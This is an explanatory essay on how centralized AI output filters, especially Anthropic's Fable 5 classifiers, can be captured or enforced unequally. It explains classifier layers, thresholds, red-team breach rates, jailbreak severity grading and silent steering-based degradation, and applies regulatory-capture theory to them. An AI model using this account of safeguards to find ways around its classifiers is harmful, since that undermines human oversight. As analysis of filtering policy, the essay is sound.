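# Capture and Discriminatory Enforcement in Centralized AI Output Filtering

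## How AI output filters work and what makes them centralized

An output filter is any mechanism that blocks, alters or reroutes an AI model's answer because of the content of the answer or the request. Some filtering happens inside the model, which its makers have trained to decline certain requests. Some happens in separate software that scores requests and answers, and some works through rules about who may hold an account. The operator is the organization that runs the filter and can change its rules. Filtering is centralized when one operator, one shared standard or one government determines what is filtered for many users or providers. A few operators serve most users of AI, so a change by one company can alter within a day what a very large number of people get from their assistants.

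Centralized filtering is open to two kinds of abuse. Someone with a stake in the rules may distort them (capture), or the filter may treat some people more harshly than others who do the same thing (discriminatory enforcement). Both are hard to detect because every filter also makes many ordinary mistakes, which anyone looking for abuse must first understand.

### Why operators filter

The main argument for filtering concerns uplift, which is help toward serious harm that a person could not get elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an unusually strict filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests showed that the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

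That is an interested party's account of its own product, but some evidence supports it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had the underlying model attack a simulated company network with weak security and no active defenders, and the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, reprints that finding and describes a biology exercise the company ran. Six teams, all using the model, designed defenses against an engineered crop disease. Three teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had only a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, though the sample was tiny. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

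The same knowledge can be used to heal or to harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic parts of snake venom. No rule about topics will separate drug developers from poisoners, so an operator must either block some honest work or let some dangerous work through. A wrong block leaves a researcher with a weaker answer or wastes an afternoon, but a miss could, in the worst case, contribute to mass deaths. An operator who accepts many wrong blocks to avoid such a miss may be sincere.

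A company may also use a broad filter to release a model sooner. Anthropic wrote that without its very broad biology filter, it would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The earlier release benefited users in every other field, as well as Anthropic, which sells the model.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable 5 how snake venom lowers blood pressure, and attaches a research article.

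An input classifier checks the request first. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a request or an answer for prohibited content, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so the article the student attached could trigger a block by itself.

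Running a full classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so for cybersecurity Anthropic first screens traffic with a probe, a light calculation on the numbers inside the main model as it processes the text. The full classifier checks only what the probe flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier two-stage design that used a small language model instead of a probe, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage doesn't affect the user, since it leads only to a closer check.

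If the student's question passes, the model may still decline it. This is called a trained refusal because developers instill the tendency during training, and it has no adjustable threshold. Anthropic tested the underlying model without classifiers on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.03% of the benign ones. Operators can influence these refusals through the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 98.51% of harmful prompts in the consumer app, which uses a system prompt, and 96.94% through developer access without one. It also refused more benign prompts in the app, at 0.49% compared with 0.01%.

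An output classifier scores an answer while the model is still producing it and can cut the answer off midway. Anthropic's earlier filter scored questions and answers separately, so it could miss a reply that looks harmless alone but is harmful as an answer to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues fixed part of this problem with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the question. When they paid people to attack both versions, the rate of serious breaches fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. The new filter required about 50% more computation, which they used the two-stage design to offset.

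Suppose a classifier flags the venom question. Many filters would show the student a refusal, but Fable 5's filter falls back to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line. In the app, the student sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the student switches back. Developers who use the programming interface (API) get only a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the API reports a classifier's block and the model's own refusal under the same heading, and only a further field identifies the classifier. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, including biology requests, to make coordinated attacks on the filter expensive. Opus has its own filter, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes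 a narrow set of requests that either fall back again to a still weaker model or stop there.

The last layer acts on the account. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find mistaken blocks. An operator that finds a pattern of misuse can suspend the account, which also blocks the user's harmless questions. It can also loosen the filter for users it has vetted.

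When someone complains that "the AI refused", the cause may be training, a system prompt, one of several classifiers or an account rule. Different staff control these mechanisms, which leave different records.

### Thresholds and the errors they trade

A classifier's threshold is the easiest part of the filter to adjust because it is just a number. Moving it changes the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. With a given classifier, an operator can reduce misses only by accepting more false positives, so lowering both rates requires a better classifier.

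Engineers often set a filter's threshold by deciding how many blocks they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their main classifier so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then hired attackers to test what still got through. They set the first stage, which uses little compute, to flag the vast majority of known attacks instead. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Since nearly all traffic is legitimate, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate.

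The miss rate is much harder to know because nobody has a list of the harmful requests that filters missed, so operators test with staged attacks instead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the new system. For Fable 5, the company built an automated attacker. It completed 5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 57% under the ordinary safeguards on the previous model, Opus 4.8. These figures measure how well a filter resists the attackers the company thought of, not what share of real harmful requests it misses.

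Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate ones. If 1,000 of 10 million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. About 98% of the requests it blocks are therefore legitimate.

In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the miss rate. The legitimate share of blocked requests is

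*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

The table varies the example while the filter goes on catching 99% of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests in 10 million | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Legitimate share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 990 | about 50,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 990 | about 5,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 99,000 | 49,500 | 33% |

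A tenfold cut in the false positive rate still leaves five wrong blocks for every right one. For wrong and right blocks to be equal in number, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

Nearly all the requests blocked by any filter for rare harms are innocent, so a critic who shows this has shown very little about the operator's motives. But the wrong blocks can also hide unequal treatment. If 40,000 of the 50,000 wrong blocks fell on speakers of one language, the overall rate would still be 0.5%, and an operator who watched only that rate would notice nothing.

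Suppose that a lower threshold cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, the filter now catches 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request caught. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the 40 requests concern nerve agents and absurd if they concern rude limericks. The classifier cannot determine whether it is worthwhile, so the operator decides.

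Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately sets its classifier to flag requests that are probably benign but close to harmful ones, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also protects against small evasions, because someone who tricks the classifier slightly gets through only the harmless requests inside the margin.

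Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The filter should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. For now, it should also block high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, although security professionals do this daily. Low-risk dual use includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The fourth category is benign use, such as debugging or reading server logs, and blocking these requests is probably an error. Retraining can change which requests the filter blocks. A classifier that the company retrained in late June 2026 stopped one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

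Because of the margin, the term "false positive" covers both mistakes that the operator would undo if it could and wrong blocks that result from its policy. Anyone judging a filter should ask for the two separately, because an engineer can fix the mistakes, but the operator has to justify the policy.

### Claude Fable 5 from launch to retuning

Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and the filter separates the two products. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). They also covered some work on building frontier AI models, where the filter at first weakened answers without notifying the user, as Fortune (2026) reported. Flagged requests in the other areas went to Opus 4.8, and users were told.

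Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions, so a long conversation with six fallbacks counts once. It also includes blocks that the company intended, so it is not a false positive rate. Most users never ask about viruses or exploits, so the average can hide a high rate among those who do. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the average would be only 3%, even though biologists could not use the model for their work.

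*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers who ran into the filter during ordinary benchmarking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked items and 55.56% when Vals counted them as failures. These results show that the blocks fell heavily on scientific and cybersecurity questions, but they do not refute the 5%, because benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic does.

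They also seem inconsistent with the 0.01% of benign prompts that Fable 5 refused in Anthropic's own test. Most likely, the company's prompts dealt with the sensitive subjects in its general usage policy and included little laboratory biology. A question that Opus answers may also not count as a refusal. A filter that relies on fallback can therefore have a very low refusal rate while many users get the weaker model, so an auditor has to count fallbacks separately.

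Anthropic deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most were harmless, then began narrowing the filter. On August 7, 2026, it announced that, in its testing, biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the plain-language rules that define allowed and blocked content, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly pass. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so the student with the venom article may be no better off.

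The 85% figure has been reported loosely. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a report for the news site The Next Web, opens with a cut of about 85% in "blocked questions" and gives the narrower version further down. The figure covers only biology, and blocks on cybersecurity did not fall with it. It also doesn't measure the change in the false positive rate, because it counts every biology fallback, including the ones Anthropic wants. If 1,000 biology questions a day fell back before, about 150 do now, but the percentage doesn't show how many of those 150 were harmless.

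Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filters later and by less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported at the start of September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per cybersecurity session. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the successor model, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at cyberattacks, though the company expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

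### Three kinds of centralization

The August rewrite is a clear case of single-provider centralization because one company edited one set of rules and the change reached its users across all its products. The people affected had no vote on the change, but they could switch providers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI providers, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the filter's interventions. Anthropic thus had a commercial reason to fix mistaken blocks, at least those affecting paying customers who could go elsewhere.

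Switching providers helps users less when several providers share a standard or a filter. Since June 2026 Anthropic has been drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for the severity of jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft grades each technique from 0 to 4 according to what it gives an attacker and how easily others could find and use it. Each company would still control its own filter, but the scale is meant to guide how developers respond, and Anthropic wants it to lead toward a "common industry bar". Assessors may use their discretion to raise the calculated grade, which favors stricter treatment, but may never lower it. If many providers adopted the scale, an overcautious grade could tighten all their filters at once, and a user who switched would meet the same block.

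A state-required filter goes further. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to keep politically forbidden content out of their answers, so no provider in the country can lawfully offer an alternative. A government may also get the filtering it wants without a standing mandate, as when Anthropic retrained a classifier alongside US officials after the export directive of June 2026.

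The three can combine. For example, a state might write an industry's scale into law after one dominant provider drafted most of it. At each step up, anyone hoping to bend the rules has fewer people to persuade, and the change affects more users.

### Capture and discriminatory enforcement

Capture occurs when a particular interest acts to steer a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and toward its own. That interest can be an outside company, an official or the operator itself. If an operator blocks too much out of caution, with nobody pushing for it, the filter has not been captured, even if it is a bad filter and competitors profit from it.

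Discriminatory enforcement is applying a rule more harshly to one group than to another when their relevant conduct is the same. Fable 5's launch filter would have discriminated if it had blocked a question from a biologist in Lagos and answered the identical question from one in Boston, with no other difference between them. The filter did block biologists more often than novelists, but that alone was not discrimination, because the two groups were asking for different things.

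Capture and discriminatory enforcement can each occur without the other. For example, firms selling security scanners could persuade an operator to prohibit all searching for software flaws, so that programmers have to buy scanners. The filter would then be captured, but it would treat every user alike, so comparing groups of users would not reveal the problem.

A classifier trained almost entirely on English examples might block a harmless question about drug doses far more often in Hindi than in English. Hindi speakers would then get worse medical information when they asked the same questions. No one asked for this or gains by it, so a search for motives would find nothing. Only a comparison of matched questions in both languages would reveal the fault. In the scanner case, the evidence lies in the history of the rule, in who proposed the change and who stood to sell more scanners.

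## Finding out who could capture a filter

Few investigators have time to read the full history of every rule in a filter. Capture theory, which grew out of the study of government agencies, helps them decide whose part in that history to check first. An invented example will help in comparing the theory's main versions. A company called Larkfield runs an AI assistant that answers tax questions, and it built a filter to deny people help with tax fraud, such as hiding income or forging receipts. Firms that prepare tax returns for a fee lose business whenever the assistant answers an honest question well.

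### Four accounts of how capture works

The economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers to new rivals, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and Stigler estimated that a $2.5 billion subsidy would have pleased the industry as much, but existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it became the standard reference for the idea.

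Stigler concluded that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a wider tax filter cost each of Larkfield's 2 million users $5 a year and brought ten preparation firms $500,000 each. Users would lose $10 million and the firms would gain $5 million. But no user would fight over $5, and most would never learn that the rule had changed, while each firm could sensibly pay someone to lobby for the wider filter.

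Stigler's evidence included state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads specialized in long hauls for which trucks could not yet compete, and where roads were better. The last result fits a public-interest explanation equally well, since heavy trucks damage bad roads.

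Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explained why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. Peltzman's regulator seeks political support, *M*. Support falls as the price *p* rises, because consumers resent paying more, and it rises with the industry's profit π, which itself depends on the price:

*M* = *M*(*p*, π), where π = *f*(*p*).

The regulator does best at the price where

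(∂*M*/∂π) × *f*′(*p*) = −∂*M*/∂*p*.

The left side is the support that the regulator gains from the industry by raising the price a little, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. At the price a monopolist would choose, a small increase adds nothing to profit (*f*′ is zero) but still angers consumers, so the regulator sets a price between the competitive and monopoly levels. If Larkfield wanted to please both its subscribers and the preparation firms, it might block advice on deductions but still answer questions about filing deadlines. An investigator therefore could not rule out capture on the basis of such concessions to users.

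Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), based their theory of capture on private information. In their model, Congress oversees an agency, which oversees a firm, and only the firm knows for certain whether its costs are high or low. Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost firm going, so a low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference, called an information rent. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the true costs. It can hide this proof but not forge it, and a low-cost firm will share its rent with the agency to keep the proof hidden.

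In the model, the agency gets only a fraction *k* of what the firm spends on favors, because favors are an inefficient form of payment. If the rent is *R*, Congress must reward the agency with at least *kR* for handing over the proof. Congress can also shrink *R* by changing the firm's contract, but this reduces efficiency. Because the agency can suppress evidence but not invent it, interests that benefit from keeping Congress ignorant have more power in the model. At Larkfield, the person to watch would be whoever measures how many honest questions the filter blocks and could withhold the result.

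In the fourth account, capture happens without payment. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a lawsuit over credit card late fees. While the case was in court, the main American regulator of national banks proposed a rule that favored the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. In 2003 the same agency proposed to free national banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its core. Kwak thinks that regulators of this kind often believed they were serving the public. ProMarket, a website on competition and regulation, quotes Kwak as saying that regulators lean toward the views of people they see as belonging to their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle.

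Cultural capture is the hardest version to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that it is difficult to distinguish from ideology, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that data to identify it are scarce. If Larkfield's safety staff all came from accounting firms, they might sincerely think that only accountants should answer tax questions, but they might also have thought so before they met any accountants.

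### What it takes to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things. First, the accuser must set out a view of the public interest that others could dispute and prove wrong. Second, the accuser must show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward a special interest. Third, the accuser must show that the special interest deliberately sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the special interest had a motive or benefited does not meet the third requirement.

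Carpenter and Moss require strong evidence of capture because they think scholars and journalists diagnose it far too readily. Every regulation moves money around, and they quote the economist Roger Noll's remark that anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. One of their examples is an American standard for cotton dust in workplaces. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied with it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the standard could also have survived because of inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or broad public support.

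*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the book, reports that a fresh look at the record found essentially no evidence for a better-known diagnosis of capture. Historians had long blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to radio stations, but every major group, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, had supported the decision.

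A strict test will miss some real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit. That is acceptable when the purpose is to accuse someone. An operator choosing who will write its rules can act on much less evidence, because keeping an interested party from making the final decision does little harm.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Moss and Carpenter express this with the benefits of a regulation *B*, its ordinary costs *K*, and the loss from capture *C*. If any positive net benefit is enough to justify the regulation, capture is weak while

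*B* − *K* − *C* > 0

and strong once the sum turns negative. Suppose Larkfield's filter prevents $20 million of fraud a year and costs honest users $3 million even when nobody interferes with it. The preparation firms' wider rule costs users another $10 million. Leaving the firms' own gains aside, the filter still does $7 million of good, so Larkfield should repeal the wider rule and keep the filter. If the filter prevented only $8 million of fraud, the same interference would make it worse than no filter at all. The firms' influence would be identical in both cases, so the label "strong" is a judgment about the whole filter and cannot be read off from how hard someone lobbied.

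Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter suspect that industries now more often press for weaker rules or lax enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Corrosive capture of a filter would let harmful requests through, so an investigator who studies only wrongly blocked requests would miss it.

### What studies of AI policymaking add

Whether AI companies push for stricter or looser rules is disputed. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives reasons to worry about rules that are too strict. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Metcalf argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites Metcalf for three features that make the AI industry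 prone to regulatory capture: it changes quickly, its companies know much more than their regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

R Street, a free-market think tank, explains how capture could happen using Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named for two groups that could both favor a ban on selling alcohol, one for profit and the other on principle. In R Street's version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, who give strict rules a moral justification. Large AI companies are the bootleggers, who support the same rules because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for compliance. The theory doesn't require anyone to lie, and the advocates may be right about the danger.

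The best reply to Metcalf is an earlier paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none of those contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The majority feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. Two of those three doubted that this was happening. One thought that rules would add little to the barrier already created by training costs of billions of dollars. The other said that developers had yet to sell their products successfully, which is a weaker reason now than it was then.

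Metcalf's three features are compatible with this reply because they make capture easier without determining its direction. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to get a rule loosened as easily as to get one tightened. But the interviews don't rule out Metcalf's fear. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them.

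The interviews provide more detail about methods. Experts named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, the selective release or withholding of information in 9, and status, one of Kwak's three influences, in 7. These counts reflect what experts considered important, and the interviewer had shown them a list of mechanisms beforehand, which may have prompted some answers.

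In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways industry influences regulation into 27 mechanisms and labeled 100 news articles with them. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

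Those totals depend heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the set they collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters set. Two people labeled each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology, would also fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company can hype its products without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is still useful for deciding where to look, and several items apply directly to filters, including companies setting standards in a consortium without other affected groups, staff moving between the regulator and the regulated, and industry funding of research.

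### Mapping the interests around a filter

The mapping starts with a sentence that states the filter's purpose precisely enough for someone to object to it. Larkfield's could be "The filter should block an answer only if it would help someone deceive a tax authority." An accountant might reply that the filter should also block bad advice, because it harms honest people too. Larkfield should settle that disagreement before asking who could capture the filter.

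Next, the investigator lists the people who write the categories of prohibited content, set the threshold, label the classifier's training examples, and fund the reviewers. The list should name individuals and their employers, because an entry such as "the policy team" hides their interests. For each task, the investigator records what those people gain if the filter blocks too much or too little, and who would notice.

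| Decision at Larkfield | Who makes it | Gain from blocking too much | Gain from blocking too little | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the categories | Six tax experts, four of them employed by preparation firms | More clients for the firms | Little | Users see refusals but not the reason; tax officials may find extra fraud years later |
| Setting the threshold | The head of safety | Fewer scandals to answer for | Thanks from the sales team | Sales staff, if users cancel; journalists, if fraud gets through |
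| Labeling examples | A contractor that Larkfield fines for missed fraud but not for false alarms | Fewer fines | None | Only someone who relabels a sample |
| Funding the reviewers | Larkfield, which renews their contract each year | A reputation for caution | More subscribers | Outside researchers, if they can get the data |

The labeling row is easy to overlook. Nobody at the contractor cares about tax policy, but a worker who loses pay for missing fraud and not for flagging an honest question will mark every doubtful question as fraud, and the classifier will learn to do the same. This is a bad incentive rather than capture, and Larkfield can fix it by fining both mistakes. The reviewers' problem is subtler. They learn how many honest questions the filter blocks, but they might lose next year's contract if they report it harshly, so they gain by keeping quiet, like the agency in Laffont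 and Tirole.

The influences Kwak describes don't fit in a column of gains, so the investigator can instead note where each person worked before, whose approval they seek and whom they consult informally. These notes prove little, but they can show that everyone who judges the filter shares one profession's outlook.

The categories deserve attention first because an outside interest can gain a lot from changing them, and the people who lose cannot see what happened. Suppose that in March the panel extended the prohibited category from "concealing income" to "individual advice on deductions", and daily blocks rose from 1,000 to 21,000. Larkfield draws a random sample of 500 from the additional blocks and finds that 490 were ordinary questions, such as whether a home office counts as a business expense. The rule has moved far from its stated purpose, in a direction that favors the preparation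 firms.

The investigator has good evidence that the firms captured the rule. The minutes show that two of their employees drafted the new wording, which Larkfield adopted unchanged, and an email shows that one of them had promised colleagues it would bring in clients. The company's lawyers had warned in January about liability for bad advice, which could also explain the change, but they had asked for a disclaimer under each answer. Only the panel had asked for a block. If the lawyers had requested the same block, the firms' efforts might have changed nothing. Without the minutes and email, the investigator could report only that the rule had shifted in the firms' favor for unknown reasons. Larkfield could still repeal the rule for failing at its stated purpose, whoever wrote it.

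Removing all the accountants from the panel would be a mistake, because Larkfield needs people who can tell a clever deduction from a fraud. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that regulators of complex industries may have to rely on the industry's knowledge even when they pursue the public interest. Larkfield could let the accountants advise while others vote. Or it could give a taxpayers' group a seat and the same information, much like the remedy Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed.

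### Where the theory fits a private operator badly

Stigler's theory depends on the state's unique power to coerce. An oil import quota, for example, binds every buyer in the country. Larkfield can refuse to answer a question, but it cannot stop another company from answering it, so the preparation firms gain less from capturing its filter than they would from a law. Shared standards and state mandates narrow that gap, so the table should also record how many other filters would adopt each decision.

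Peltzman's calculation also changes when users can leave. Angry consumers cost his regulator support, while angry users cancel their Larkfield subscriptions, often sooner than a politician would lose votes. But this pressure doesn't help users who don't know the filter blocked them unnecessarily, and the people harmed by a filter that is too loose may not be customers.

The three levels in Laffont and Tirole's model (Congress, agency and firm) partly merge here, because the company that holds the private information also polices the product. The model can still roughly apply inside the company, with the board in the place of Congress, the safety staff as the agency and the product team as the firm. It then matters whether the safety staff can report to the board without going through the product team. But a board that wants high sales as much as the product team does is a poor substitute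 for Congress, and it has no voters to answer to.

Carpenter and Moss's test needs the most adjustment. A public agency has a legal duty to the public, and its comment letters and hearings leave a record that investigators can search. A private company may pursue profit and can usually keep its minutes private. The fairest benchmark is therefore the purpose the operator has announced to its users, since it chose those words and people relied on them. For example, blocking rude jokes is not capture if the operator openly sells a cautious assistant for schools.

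When the suspected interest is the operator itself, the requirement of deliberate action is almost always met, because the operator makes every change to its own filter on purpose. The requirement therefore doesn't separate guilty operators from innocent ones, and the dispute is instead over whether the operator's stated safety reason explains why it blocked those particular requests.

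## Checking whether the operator uses the filter against rivals

Businesses used content controls against their competitors long before AI filters existed. Three such cases show how a system for stopping harmful material can end up protecting someone's commercial interests.

### Printers, comic books and a blocking list

In 1557 the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal books and presses. The crown wanted the searches to suppress heresy and sedition, but the company's members also used them to stop outsiders from printing books that only members had the right to sell. In the early 1580s John Wolfe, a printer who belonged to the Fishmongers' Company, openly printed such books, and the Stationers' officers searched his premises. The company later admitted Wolfe and made him its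 beadle, the officer who hunted down illegal printers. The established firms did the enforcing themselves, so they didn't need to bribe or persuade anyone else to protect them.

American comic book publishers adopted the Comics Code in October 1954, after Senate hearings on whether comics caused juvenile delinquency. Their trade association ran the reviews, and many distributors would not handle a comic without its seal. The code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and vampires and ghouls from stories. These bans had little effect on publishers of superheroes and teenage humor, but EC Comics had built its business on titles such as *The Vault of Horror*. EC's competitors had written the rules, though they may have acted mainly to head off legislation, since the public anger was real.

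The reviewers' discretion also did damage. EC submitted a reprint of "Judgment Day", a story in which an astronaut refuses to admit a planet of robots to a galactic republic because its orange robots discriminate against its blue ones. The last panel reveals that the astronaut is Black. According to EC, the code's administrator, Charles Murphy, told the company to make the astronaut white, though no rule in the code required it. EC's publisher, William Gaines, threatened to go public and printed the story unchanged, in the last comic book EC issued before it concentrated on *Mad* magazine.

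In the Newzbin2 case (2011), the pressure to expand the filter came from outside the operator. The British internet provider BT ran a system called Cleanfeed, which blocked images of child sexual abuse, a purpose that almost nobody opposed. Film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. BT fought the request and lost. The judge put the cost to BT at about £5,000 to set up the block and £100 for each update, which was low because BT already had the equipment.

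### Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development

Anthropic's limit on AI development is harder to judge than any of these, because the company had both a plausible safety reason and an obvious commercial reason for it.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8. A fourth area, where the model would be limited without users seeing it, appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. There the company wrote that it would make the model less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design.

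*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which change numbers inside the model as it runs to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It could also apply light retraining that adjusts only a small set of parameters. With any of these methods, Fable 5 would still answer, and the user could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best the model could produce.

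Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Some reports gave 0.05%, but the system card's original wording, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also quoted, gives 0.03%. The limit could still affect a large share of an individual organization's requests. If exactly 0.1% of organizations had received all the weakened answers and had sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more traffic than average, so the true share was likely lower, but it can't be calculated from the two published figures.

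Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards. It cited its February 2026 risk report, which said it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. In the report, Anthropic named three ways it might be speeding up others: they could train on Claude's answers, they could learn its methods through leaks or inference, and its commercial success could attract investment to the whole field. The list did not include customers who ask Claude for help with training code, though the general worry could extend to them.

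Anthropic also pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would apply to the people most willing to break those terms.

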